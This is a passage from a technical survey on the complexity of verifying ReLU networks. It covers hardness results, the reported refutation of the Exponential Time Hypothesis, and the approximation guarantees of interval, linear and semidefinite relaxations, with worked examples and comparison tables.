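The margin has to grow with m because the total effect of the noise also grows with m. Soltanalian illustrated this with networks made of up to 128 separate eight-clause blocks, and measured the noise level at which the bound on the shift still guaranteed the right answer half the time. This level stayed at about 0.0011 regardless of the number of blocks when every block contained a contradiction, but fell to 0.0000085 for 128 blocks when only one did. An ordinary 3-SAT reduction guarantees only one unsatisfied clause, so the proof needs Håstad's gap even though the theorem is about exact verification.

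A fast verifier for noisy networks would give a randomised algorithm for 3-SAT. The algorithm translates the formula into a network, adds noise, and runs the verifier for up to 100 times its expected running time. It answers "satisfiable" if the verifier reports a violation. The verifier runs out of time with probability at most 1%, and generating the noise from finitely many random bits adds at most 1% to the error probability. Including the risk that the noise changes the answer, the total error probability is at most slightly over 2%.

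The same calculation shows that, for large m, the noisy maximum is almost always above 0.323m for satisfiable formulas and below 0.310m for the others. So under the same assumption, no algorithm can guarantee an upper bound within 4% of the maximum in expected polynomial time on all noisy networks.

The adversary still chooses the network before the noise is added, and the noise is small. The nonzero weights and biases that encode the clauses have magnitudes of at least ⅓, so typical noise changes them by less than 0.2% and leaves the formula recognisable. In Soltanalian's simulations at a noise level of 0.042, the answer remained correct in 69.5% of cases with one block and 99.1% with 128. At 0.063, the noise systematically shifted the maximum in one direction, and adding blocks no longer brought the rate close to 100%. The theorem does not cover noise strong enough to make the formula unrecognisable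 or predict running times on trained networks.

### One input and four neurons per layer

The clause-counting network needs a layer of 4m neurons, so a natural restriction is to fix the width (the number of neurons in each hidden layer) and let only the depth grow.

Output bounds are easy to compute when every layer has width 1. Each layer computes ReLU(ah + b) from a single number h, and this function is monotone in h. The whole network is therefore monotone too, so if it has one input, its largest and smallest outputs over an interval can be found by evaluating it at the two endpoints.

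The hardness remains even for networks of width 4 with one input between 0 and 1. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that deciding whether such a network ever outputs 0 is NP-complete. For every fixed η > 0, it is also NP-hard to distinguish a minimum output of 0 from one of at least (1/8 − η)m, where m is the number of clauses in the encoded formula.

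The single input stores a whole assignment in its base-4 digits, with 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, "true, false" becomes 0.13 in base 4, which is ¼ + 3/16 = 7/16. Valid inputs lie between ¼ and ½ if the first digit is 1, and above ¾ if it is 3, so a continuous function can output the first digit by rising from 1 to 3 between ½ and ¾. Binary digits would not work because the first binary digit jumps at ½ and a ReLU network is continuous.

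For each clause, the network sets a flag and reads the digits one at a time, clearing the flag when it finds a true term. It moves each digit to the end of the number after reading it, which restores the original input for the next clause. The output is the number of flags still set at the end. For the formula "(a or not b) and (not a or b)", the input 7/16 clears only the first flag, so the output is 1. The input 5/16, which stands for "true, true", clears both flags, so the output is 0.

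Most numbers between 0 and 1 encode no assignment, and at one of them the count might be 0 even though the formula is unsatisfiable. The fractal gadget penalises these inputs. It applies the following function n times, where n is the number of variables:

- If the first base-4 digit of x is 1, the result is 4x − 1.
- If the first digit is 3, the result is 4x − 3.
- If the first digit is 0 or 2, the result is 1.

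The function removes a valid first digit and moves the others up one place. An invalid first digit gives 1, which the function maps to itself. For example, 7/16 becomes 3/4 and then 0, while 0.6 becomes 1 and stays there. For n = 2, the result is 0 only at 5/16, 7/16, 13/16 and 15/16. Every further application doubles the number of zeros, so n copies of one small block single out 2^n points of the interval. The network adds m times the gadget's result to its count of unsatisfied clauses.

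This function jumps at ¼ and ¾, so Bournez and colleagues replace each jump with a steep slope of width ε. The slopes create extra zeros very close to numbers with fewer than n valid digits. A filter fills in the missing digits with 1s, so the network treats such an input almost like a valid assignment. Later layers can magnify the remaining discrepancy exponentially, so the proof sets ε = 4^−(m² + m + 2mn + 2n + 2) to keep the resulting error in the count below 1/16.

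For five variables and ten clauses, ε is about 10^−134. Writing this number takes polynomially many digits, as the theory requires, but ordinary floating-point arithmetic cannot distinguish ¼ from ¼ − 10^−134. If the input has only 32 bits, a verifier can run the network on all 4.3 billion values. The hardness of one-input networks therefore depends on exact arithmetic and on an input whose precision grows with the size of the formula.

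In exact arithmetic, fixing the width at 4 doesn't make approximation easier under any of the usual measures of error. Bournez and colleagues built a similar width-4 network whose output N is 0 for some input if the formula is satisfiable and at least ½ for every input if it isn't. The maximum of ReLU(¼ − N) is therefore ¼ if the formula is satisfiable and 0 if it isn't, so guaranteeing any multiplicative factor or relative error would decide satisfiability. Widths 2 and 3 remain open. At width 3, no neuron is free to carry the gadget's result while the network evaluates the clauses.

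Some controllers apply the same network repeatedly. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, build a width-4 network that simulates any given computer program when its output is repeatedly fed back as input. If the number of steps is unlimited, whether the values ever enter a given region is undecidable, so no algorithm always answers correctly, however long it runs. This result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

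### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) stated that, for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^(cn). OpenAI's refutation of October 2026 and a second one by Anthropic both consist of faster algorithms for 3-SAT. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give their running time as

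2^O(n × log log n / √(log n))

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. With a million variables and base-2 logarithms, the factor multiplying n is still 0.97, before including the constant hidden in the O. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this kind give no advantage on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables.

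ETH implies P ≠ NP, but P ≠ NP doesn't imply ETH. The refutation therefore affects only results that need the stronger statement:

| Result | Assumption | After the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Factors ruled out for the radius and the maximum output | P ≠ NP | stands |
| Hardness at width 4 | P ≠ NP | stands |
| Hardness under noise | NP not contained in BPP | stands |
| No fixed exponent as the number of inputs grows | FPT ≠ W[1] | stands |
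| Nearly linear factor for local Lipschitz constants | ETH as published, but P ≠ NP is enough | stands |
| Running-time bound for approximating the ℓ1 radius | ETH | loses its premise |
| Running-time bound n^Ω(d) for networks with d inputs | ETH | loses its premise |

The Lipschitz theorem by Jordan and Dimakis assumes only P ≠ NP, because it relies on Zuckerman's result on independent sets, which needs no stronger assumption. For the independent-set network, the hardness factor is nearly linear in the number of inputs and neurons, but only about the square root of the number of weights. Graphs with few edges always have large independent sets, so a hard graph with n vertices has nearly n² edges, and the network needs a weight for each.

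The refutation does speed up exact computation of these networks' Lipschitz constants. Each constant is n times the size of a graph's largest independent set, and according to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), the refutation implies subexponential algorithms for finding that set.

### Lower bounds from a weaker hypothesis

Brunner and colleagues propose replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt stated in 1990. Under this hypothesis, for every ε > 0, no algorithm decides the satisfiability of formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)). Brunner and colleagues prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to the same statement for 3-SAT with the number of variables in place of L. The new algorithms are consistent with it, because n × log log n / √(log n) eventually exceeds n^(1−ε) for every fixed ε > 0.

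Under this hypothesis, a polynomial-time reduction from a formula of size s to an instance of size N, where N is about s^b, rules out algorithms that run in 2^(N^(1/b − ε)) time. Soltanalian's network has four ReLUs per clause, so b = 1. No algorithm can therefore exactly verify networks with N neurons in one hidden layer in 2^(N^(1−ε)) time. Brunner and colleagues also show that, under the hypothesis, satisfiability stays hard even with a constant gap between how many clauses can be satisfied in satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. The network turns this into a gap in the maximum output, so approximating that maximum within some fixed factor above 1 takes almost as long.

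The corollary by Weng and colleagues ruled out approximating the ℓ1 radius within (1 − o(1)) ln n in time 2^o(n^c), for some unspecified constant c between 0 and 1. For any fixed fraction of ln n, such as 0.99 ln n, a bound of this form holds under a weaker assumption than the Satisfiability Hypothesis. It is enough that 3-SAT takes time 2^(n^a) for some a > 0, since a polynomial-size reduction only makes the exponent smaller. However, the bound rules out little in practice. For a factor of 0.99 ln n, the exponent b in Dinur and Steurer's set-cover construction is at least 500, so c is at most 1/500. For a billion neurons, n^(1/500) is 1.04, so the bound excludes only algorithms that take about two steps.

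Froese and colleagues used ETH to argue that checking every linear region of a network, which takes time n^((ℓ−1)d) up to a polynomial factor, is essentially optimal when the number of layers ℓ is fixed. The Satisfiability Hypothesis restores most of this conclusion:

1. Split the m clauses of a 3-SAT formula into √m groups of √m clauses each. Each group has at most 7^√m satisfying assignments to its own variables, because a clause with three variables has seven.
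2. Create a point for each of these assignments, and link points from different groups if their assignments agree on shared variables. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some √m points, one from each group, are all linked to each other.
3. Apply the reduction by Froese and colleagues from this clique problem to verification. It gives a network whose number of inputs d is proportional to √m and whose size N is 2^O(√m).

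An algorithm with running time N^O(d^(1−ε)) would then solve 3-SAT in time 2^O(m^(1−ε/2)), which contradicts the hypothesis. The exponent of N must therefore grow almost in proportion to the number of inputs. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) instead derives running-time bounds from FPT ≠ W[1], an assumption that refuting ETH does not rule out.

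## What interval and linear bounds guarantee

No fast verifier can guarantee close bounds on every network unless P = NP, but one can still be close on some. The simplest fast verifiers bound each neuron in turn, using intervals or straight lines, and their bounds are always valid in exact arithmetic. On every maximum-cut network, the linear bounds are also at most twice the true maximum. On other networks, the error can be arbitrarily large, even for the best possible method that treats neurons one at a time.

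### Interval propagation

Interval propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer. To find the largest value of a weighted sum, the verifier takes the upper limit of each term with a positive weight and the lower limit of each term with a negative weight, then adds the bias. Swapping the limits gives the smallest value. ReLU never decreases, so it turns the limits l and u into ReLU(l) and ReLU(u). The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

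The method is sound because whenever all inputs of a layer lie within their limits, so do all its outputs. It loses precision because it does not account for which values can occur together. For example, the network G for the five-node cycle computes the sum of |x_i − x_j| over the five edges. Every difference lies between −1 and 1, so each of the ten neurons lies between 0 and 1, and the interval bound is 10. The true maximum is 4. ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and ReLU(x_2 − x_1) can each reach 1, but never at the same input.

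### The triangle relaxation

A neuron is stable if its input z keeps the same sign over the whole region. It then either passes z on or outputs 0, and a linear program can represent it exactly. For an unstable neuron, whose limits satisfy l < 0 < u, the triangle relaxation replaces the equation y = ReLU(z) with three inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u/(u − l) × (z − l)

The last line joins the endpoints of the ReLU graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above this line. Every true pair (z, y) therefore satisfies all three inequalities, so the linear program's maximum is at least the network's maximum. The relaxation is loosest at z = 0, where it allows y to be as large as −ul/(u − l) instead of 0.

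In the cycle network, l = −1 and u = 1, so the line is (z + 1)/2. The two neurons of an edge with difference z sum to at most (z + 1)/2 + (−z + 1)/2 = 1, so the bound for five edges is 5. The linear program reaches this value when all inputs are ½, because it allows every neuron to output ½ there. The real network outputs 0 on the same input.

For networks with one hidden layer, *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2021) bounds the absolute error in terms of the distance between the input that maximises the relaxation and the one that maximises the network. A direct argument gives a bound without that distance. At the input that the linear program selects, each unstable neuron with a positive output weight c makes the relaxation overestimate the true output by at most c × (−ul)/(u − l). Neurons with negative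 weights add nothing to the overestimate, because the relaxation never allows y to fall below ReLU(z). Since the true output at that input is at most the network's maximum, the total error is at most the sum of c × (−ul)/(u − l) over the unstable neurons with positive weights.

A verifier can compute this sum and report it with its bound. For the cycle, the sum is 10 × ½ = 5, while the actual error is 1. In deeper networks, errors in early layers widen the gap between the limits l and u of later neurons, which makes those neurons' triangles larger.

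### Propagating lines backwards

Solving linear programs is slow for large networks. Fast-Lin, the method of Weng and colleagues, avoids them by using only one line above and one below each unstable neuron:

u/(u − l) × z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) × (z − l)

To find an upper bound on the output, the verifier works backwards:

1. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons. It replaces each neuron with a positive weight by its upper line, and each neuron with a negative weight by its lower line.
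2. The result is a linear expression in the neurons of the previous layer. The verifier repeats the replacement until only the network's inputs remain.
3. It maximises this linear function over the ball of radius ε. The maximum is the value at the centre plus ε times the size of the coefficients, which for ℓ∞ is the sum of their absolute values.

Each replacement can only raise the expression, so the final value is a valid upper bound. The lines depend on limits l and u for every neuron, which the verifier computes by running the same procedure layer by layer, starting with the first. Bisection on ε then gives a certified radius.

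CROWN, a successor by some of the same researchers, keeps the upper line but sets the slope of the lower one to 1 if u is greater than −l and to 0 otherwise, which leaves the smaller area between the lines. Another widely used method, DeepPoly, is mathematically identical to CROWN, as Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) point out in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, describes these methods and interval propagation as one algorithm with different settings for how many layers it works backwards. Interval propagation never works backwards, and a common compromise does so only from the last layer.

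The network F = 1 − max(x_1, x_2) at the input (3, 2) shows the difference. Its true ℓ∞ radius is 2. For ε = 1.6, only the neuron with input x_1 − x_2 is unstable, with limits −2.2 and 4.2, and F = 1 − ReLU(x_1 − x_2) − x_2. Fast-Lin's lower line has slope 4.2/6.4, about 0.66, so

F ≤ 1 − 0.66(x_1 − x_2) − x_2 = 1 − 0.66x_1 − 0.34x_2

The right-hand side is largest at the smallest inputs, 1.4 and 0.4, where it is about −0.06. This proves that no change of size 1.6 flips the decision. CROWN uses slope 1 and gets F ≤ 1 − x_1, which is at most −0.4. This is the true maximum of F.

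| Method | Bound on the cycle (true maximum 4) | Certified radius of F at (3, 2) (true radius 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 10 | 1 |
| Fast-Lin | 5 | 1.65 |
| CROWN | 5 | 2 |
| Triangle relaxation | 5 | 2 |

All three linear methods give the same bound on the cycle because every output weight there is positive, so only the upper line matters.

### A factor of two and how to lose it

The calculation for the cycle works for every maximum-cut network over the unit box. The two neurons of each edge together contribute at most 1 to the relaxation, and every edge reaches this limit when all inputs are ½. The triangle bound therefore equals the number of edges, which is at most twice the maximum cut. The interval bound is twice the number of edges, so it is at most four times the maximum cut.

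The factor of 2 is the best possible for the triangle relaxation. A graph with 100 nodes and an edge between every pair has 4,950 edges, and its maximum cut contains 50 × 50 = 2,500 of them, a ratio of 1.98.

This guarantee also applies to the robustness radius at the centre of the box. For every maximum-cut network and every positive threshold, the triangle relaxation certifies at least half the true radius there. In the cycle example, the maximum output within an ℓ∞ distance ε of the centre is 8ε, while the triangle bound is 10ε and the interval bound is 20ε. If the decision flips when G exceeds 2, the true radius is 0.25, the triangle relaxation certifies 0.2 and interval bounds certify 0.1.

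Changing the last bias can make the ratio between an output bound and the true maximum arbitrarily large. Subtracting 3.9 from the cycle's output gives a true maximum of 0.1 and a triangle bound of 1.1, which is 11 times as large. Subtracting 4 gives a true maximum of 0 and a triangle bound of 1, so no finite factor relates them.

For the radius, a negative weight and a distant flip are enough to remove every guarantee. Consider

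F = |a − b| − |a − c| − |b − c| − 1 + ReLU(s − 999)

at the input where a, b, c and s are all 0. The first three terms never add up to more than 0, so the decision flips only when s exceeds 1,000. Within distance ε, however, the triangle relaxation allows |a − b| to equal 2ε when a = b = c. Its bound is then 2ε − 1, and it certifies a radius of only ½. The approximation ratio is 2,000, and replacing 999 with a larger number makes it as large as desired.

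### The convex relaxation barrier

Early measurements on trained networks fell between these extremes. In 2018, Weng and colleagues compared average ℓ∞ radii over 100 images of handwritten digits, with a randomly chosen wrong class for each. The networks had 20 neurons per layer, small enough for Reluplex to compute the exact radius:

| Layers | Fast-Lin | Triangle relaxation | Exact | Exact divided by Fast-Lin |
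|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0309 | 0.0319 | 0.0777 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.0229 | 0.0246 | 0.0682 | 3.0 |

Fast-Lin was more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. Solving the linear programs in full raised the certified radius by only 3% and 7%, so most of the loss came from the triangles rather than Fast-Lin's shortcuts. No exact radius was available for networks with 1,024 neurons per layer. Attacks on these networks found changes that averaged four times Fast-Lin's radius with two layers and almost seven times with three. The exact radius may be closer to Fast-Lin's, since an attack can miss the smallest change.

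Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, tested whether better algorithms of this kind could close the gap. The triangle is the optimal convex relaxation of a single ReLU because it is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between its limits. Salman and colleagues showed that Fast-Lin, CROWN and related methods all solve this relaxation or a looser one. They also proved that a family of dual methods, which start from the original non-convex problem, cannot give better bounds than the triangle.

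They then computed the optimal relaxation exactly by solving separate linear programs for the bounds of every hidden neuron. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. On ten images of digits, the certified radii of networks with ordinary or adversarial training were still 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the changes an attack found. For networks trained to have good linear bounds, the factor was below 1.5.

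A second experiment estimated the robust error, the share of test images that some change of size at most ε causes a network to misclassify. The networks below have two hidden layers of 100 neurons. An exact solver with a time limit of one hour gave the ranges in the third column, and the last two columns are upper bounds:

| Training | ε | True robust error | Optimal triangle relaxation | Fast linear bounds |
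|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.03 | 20–49% | 66% | 76% |
| adversarial | 0.1 | 16–34% | 62% | 71% |
| for good linear bounds | 0.1 | 14% | 17% | 18% |

The optimal relaxation improved on the fast bounds but remained far from the true values for the first two networks. It is optimal for each neuron separately, but this does not make it close to optimal for the whole network. The third network shows that training can make the same relaxation nearly exact.

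### Several neurons at once

To pass this barrier, a verifier needs inequalities that include more variables than a single neuron's total input and its output. The network x_2 + ReLU(x_1 − x_2) computes the larger of two inputs. Over the unit square, the triangle relaxation gives a maximum of 1.5, because at x_1 = x_2 = 1 it allows the ReLU to output ½. Both inputs are at most 1, so the ReLU's output is at most 1 − x_2. Adding this inequality gives the true maximum of 1. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) uses inequalities of this type. Each one covers a single ReLU but includes all the separate inputs that feed it. The paper's fast algorithm gave better results than the best possible algorithm restricted to triangles.

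These inequalities don't help with the cycle. The inputs 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 give four of the five edges the value 1, and their average is the centre of the box. Any relaxation of the eight neurons on those four edges must therefore allow all of them to output ½ at the centre. The same holds for every other choice of four edges, so the bound remains 5 unless some group includes neurons from all five. The smallest convex set for the whole layer gives the exact maximum for every network with one hidden layer, which is 4 here. Describing that set can take exponentially many inequalities, and computing the maximum over it is as hard as exact verification.

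With more hidden layers, even this computationally demanding relaxation can fail. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives a network whose first hidden layer has two neurons, u_1 and u_2, and whose output is |u_1 − 1| + |u_2 − 1|. Some inputs produce the pair (2, 0) and others (0, 2), but none produces their average, (1, 1), and the true minimum output is 1. Any convex relaxation of the first layer must include (1, 1), where the output is 0, and a relaxation that treats each layer separately cannot exclude this point in later layers. Scaling up the output weights makes the error arbitrarily large.

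Mao and colleagues show that the error is still unlimited when a relaxation treats any fixed fraction below 1 of the layers jointly, because adding enough layers that copy their inputs separates the two parts of the network again. Their theorems, which they formalised in Lean, need no assumption such as P ≠ NP. But the theorems apply only to convex relaxations, and a complete verifier can avoid this limitation by splitting the problem into cases.

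### Functions that some network makes easy to analyse

Different networks can compute the same function, and some are easier to bound than others. If designers could always choose an easy one, loose relaxations would matter less. Baader and colleagues call an analysis precise if it gives the exact output range on every box of inputs, large or small. The table shows whether each kind of piecewise linear function has a ReLU network with a precise analysis:

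| Function | Intervals | Triangle relaxation | Whole-layer relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| one input, never decreasing | yes | yes | yes |
| one input, convex | not always | yes | yes |
| one input, any shape | not always | not settled by Baader and colleagues | yes |
| larger of two inputs | no | no | yes |

No ReLU network that computes |x| has exact interval bounds on every input range. For the obvious network, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), interval analysis gives an upper bound of 2 on the range from −1 to 1, while the triangle relaxation gives the correct bound of 1. The triangle relaxation is also precise for more networks than DeepPoly with a fixed lower slope. A convex function with n linear pieces has n − 1 bends, and the neuron at each bend can be active to the left or the right of it. The triangle relaxation is precise for all 2^(n−1) resulting networks, whereas DeepPoly with a fixed lower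 slope of 0 is precise for only one network of a comparable form.

The triangle relaxation is not precise for any network that computes the maximum of two inputs, however large the network. Baader and colleagues prove this by choosing a point where the inputs are equal and a neighbourhood of it within which every neuron either is stable or switches exactly on the line x_1 = x_2. They can then replace the network with x_2 + ReLU(x_1 − x_2) without loosening the relaxation, but the relaxation is not precise for that network. The failure is striking because the maximum function is monotone, so its values at two corners of a box give its exact range.

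Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, study the consequences for classifiers. For three equally spaced points on a line with alternating labels, a network can be robust at each point for every radius below half the spacing. But for every such network, interval analysis fails to prove robustness at some radius in this range. The limit is stronger for networks with one hidden layer. If the points are 2 apart, no such network can have an interval proof of robustness at radius α for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, which is nine or more when α = ½.

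These results concern exact ranges or restricted networks. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proved that every continuous function on a closed, bounded box can be approximated by a ReLU network whose interval bounds are nearly exact. Wang and colleagues later extended the theorem to other activation functions. Large enough networks can therefore have interval proofs for radii as close to the limit as desired.

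Mao and colleagues prove that for every piecewise linear function and every given input region, some network computes the function there and has exact bounds on that region under the whole-layer relaxation. They present this as impossible for single-neuron relaxations, but the impossibility proof requires exact bounds on every box, not just on one given region. Their construction clips the output at its true minimum and maximum, which also gives exact interval bounds on a single region. Clipping this way requires already knowing the maximum that the verifier is meant to compute. For the cycle, 4 − ReLU(4 − G) equals G on the unit box, and its interval bounds are exactly 0 and 4. When the inputs range only from 0 to ½, the true maximum is 2 but the interval upper bound is still 4.

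### Rounding

A verifier can allow for its own rounding errors by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Its interval then contains the network's output in exact arithmetic, but not necessarily the output a computer produces. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Suppose a network adds neuron values of 16,777,216, 1 and 1 in that order, subtracts 16,777,216, and then subtracts the result from 1. The exact output is −1, but the computed output is 1, so the decision is different. If the computer adds the two ones first, it gets −1. A proof about a deployed network therefore has to cover the precision and order of its operations, and may no longer hold when the same weights run on different hardware or software.

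## Approximation ratios proved for semidefinite relaxations

The triangle relaxation bounds each neuron separately and can overestimate the output of a maximum-cut network by a factor of 2. Semidefinite programs (SDPs) also include products of pairs of variables, which gives provably better factors for some networks: 1.14 for maximum-cut networks, and 1.783 for every network with one hidden layer, no biases and no negative output weights. If output weights can be negative, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant factor on all networks unless P = NP.

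### From ReLUs to a semidefinite program

A neuron with total input y outputs z = ReLU(y) exactly when

z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z² = z × y

The equation forces z to be either 0 or y, and the two inequalities make it the larger one. In *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) impose these constraints on every neuron, with y = Wx for a layer with weight matrix W. They also rewrite the limits l ≤ x ≤ u on each input as x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu.

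The products make this problem hard, so the relaxation gives each product its own variable. For one input and one neuron, the pairwise products of 1, x and z form a 3 × 3 matrix, and the constraints are linear in its entries. A symmetric matrix with 1 in its top left corner comes from real numbers x and z exactly when it has no negative eigenvalues and has rank one (all its rows are multiples of a single row). Dropping the rank condition leaves a semidefinite program, whose maximum is a valid upper bound.

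The relaxation also has a geometric description. Every number becomes a vector, whose component along a fixed unit vector e is the number's value, and products become dot products. The rank-one condition would force all vectors to be parallel to e. The equation z² = z × y makes z perpendicular to z − y, which places z on a sphere whose diameter runs from 0 to y. The largest value of z on this sphere is

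(value of y + length of y) / 2

This equals ReLU(y) if y is parallel to e, and exceeds it if y is tilted.

For a single neuron, the SDP can be looser than the triangle relaxation. If the neuron's input y ranges from −1 to 3, the triangle relaxation allows an output of 0.75 at y = 0, and the SDP allows 0.87. The SDP's advantage comes from considering neurons together. Take ReLU(x_1 + x_2) + ReLU(x_1 − x_2) with both inputs between −1 and 1. The true maximum is 2, the triangle relaxation gives 3, and the SDP gives 1 + √2, about 2.41. In the SDP, the vectors x_1 and x_2 have length at most 1, so the squared lengths of their sum and difference add up to at most 4, and the two can't both have length 2. The triangle relaxation bounds each neuron separately, as if its total input could reach 2 regardless of the other's.

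Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this advantage grows with the size of the network when the weights are random. Their network has d inputs between −1 and 1 and m neurons with output weight 1, and each entry of the input weight matrix W is +1 or −1 at random. Each neuron's total input ranges from −d to d, so the triangle relaxation allows every neuron to output d/2 when all inputs are 0. The linear bound is therefore at least md/2. The SDP bound is at most a constant times m√d + d√m, except with probability e^(−(m + d)). The proof shows that the squared lengths of the neuron vectors sum to at most d times the square of W's largest singular value, which is about √m + √d for random signs.

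With 10,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, md/2 is 50 million and m√d + d√m is 2 million. The true maximum grows at the same rate as the SDP bound, because random inputs of ±1 give an output of about 0.4m√d, and matching each input's sign to the sum of its weights gives at least about 0.8d√m. On these networks, the SDP's approximation factor therefore stays below a constant, while the linear bound's grows without limit.

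The same paper compares the bounds on trained networks. The table shows the share of 1,000 images of handwritten digits that each method failed to certify against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1. The last row shows the share that an attack changed successfully, which is a lower limit for every method:

| Method | Trained with gradient bounds | Trained with linear bounds | Trained against attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
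| SDP | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Linear program | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Gradient bound | 35% | 93% | not applicable |
| Attack | 15% | 18% | 9% |

The first two networks have one hidden layer and the third has three. Each of the other certificates works well only on the network trained for it, while the SDP works on all three. The SDP took about 25 minutes per image, compared with 5 for the linear program. With several hidden layers, the SDP also needs limits on the hidden neurons' values. Without them, it failed on more than 90% of the images.

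### Maximum-cut networks

The maximum output of a maximum-cut network over the unit box is the graph's maximum cut. Goemans and Williamson's 1995 SDP for that problem assigns every node a unit vector and counts each edge as (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between the vectors at its ends. A cut corresponds to assigning one vector to every node in the first group and its opposite to every node in the second, so the SDP's maximum is at least the maximum cut.

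Goemans and Williamson limit the error by turning the vectors back into a cut. A random hyperplane through the origin separates two vectors at angle θ with probability θ/π, which is always at least 0.878 times (1 − cos θ)/2, the edge's contribution to the SDP's bound. The ratio is smallest at about 134 degrees. The average number of edges cut is therefore at least 0.878 times the SDP's bound. The maximum cut is at least as large as this average, so the bound is at most 1/0.878, or about 1.14, times the true maximum.

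In the five-node cycle, the best vectors for neighbouring nodes are 144 degrees apart. Each edge adds 0.905 to the bound, for a total of 4.52. A random plane separates each pair of neighbours with probability 0.8, so the average cut has four edges, which is the maximum possible.

The general ReLU relaxation gives a slightly weaker bound. Goemans and Williamson's SDP uses the fact that the maximum occurs at inputs of 0 and 1, where |x_i − x_j| equals its square. In the relaxation by Raghunathan and colleagues, the two neurons of an edge together contribute the length of x_i − x_j instead of the squared length, and a length between 0 and 1 exceeds its square. On the cycle, the resulting bound is 5 × sin 72°, or about 4.76.

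An argument using random planes also limits the error of this relaxation. If the average contribution per edge is a, a random plane cuts at least a fraction (2/π)arcsin(a) of the edges on average, and the maximum cut contains at least half of them. The ratio of the bound to the maximum cut is therefore at most √2, with the worst case at a = 1/√2, where the two fractions are equal. Complete graphs come arbitrarily close to this ratio.

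| Method | Cycle (true 4) | 100 nodes, all linked (true 2,500) | Guaranteed factor | Certified radius for the cycle (true 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle relaxation | 5 | 4,950 | 2 | 0.20 |
| ReLU SDP | 4.76 | 3,518 | 1.41 | 0.21 |
| Goemans–Williamson SDP | 4.52 | 2,500 | 1.14 | 0.22 |

The last column gives the ℓ∞ radius at the centre of the box if the decision flips when the output exceeds 2. As with the triangle relaxation, the guaranteed factors also apply to this radius, but they no longer hold if the last bias changes.

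Håstad's theorem ruled out guaranteed factors below 17/16, or about 1.06, but left open whether a fast algorithm could do better than 1.14. Khot and others showed in the 2000s that none can if the Unique Games Conjecture holds and P ≠ NP. The conjecture concerns a special case of label cover, the problem from which the set-cover proof starts. In this case, the label at one end of a link determines the only acceptable label at the other. The conjecture states that for every ε > 0, with enough labels, it is NP-hard to distinguish instances where some labelling satisfies a fraction 1 − ε of the links from instances where no labelling satisfies more than a fraction ε.

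*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, with a certificate checked in Lean. Therefore, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor below 1/0.878 for the maximum output of these networks. The same limit applies to their ℓ∞ Lipschitz constants, which are twice the maximum cut.

### Grothendieck's inequality

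For a network with one hidden layer, let v be the list of output weights and let s contain a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. The gradient is then Wᵀdiag(v)s, the sum of the active neurons' weight vectors multiplied by their output weights. The ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant is the largest sum of absolute slopes. Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, study the maximum of

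‖Wᵀdiag(v)s‖₁ over all 0/1 vectors s

This is a formal Lipschitz constant, because it counts every on-off pattern that one can write down, including patterns that no input produces. An SDP for it takes three steps:

1. Write the sum of absolute values as a maximum over signs. It is the largest value of the sum of v_i × W_ij × s_i × t_j over all i and j, where each t_j is +1 or −1.
2. Replace each s_i by (r_0 + r_i)/2, where r_0 and r_i are signs. If r_0 = 1, this gives 0 or 1 as required. Flipping every sign leaves the sum unchanged, so allowing r_0 = −1 does not raise the maximum.
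3. Replace all signs by unit vectors and their products by dot products.

Grothendieck's inequality of 1953 states that, for every matrix, a step like the third raises the maximum by at most a constant factor K. The exact value of K is unknown but lies between 1.67 and 1.783. The SDP's bound is therefore less than 1.783 times the formal constant. In the earlier example of a convex network with weight vectors (2, 1), (−1, 2) and (0, −2), the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant is 4 and the SDP gives 4.06. With a margin of 10, the certified radius is 2.46 and the true radius is 2.5.

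For ℓ2, the squared length of the gradient is a quadratic form with no negative eigenvalues. Nesterov proved that the SDP value for such forms is within a factor of π/2 of the true value, so the estimate of the Lipschitz constant is within a factor of √(π/2), about 1.25.

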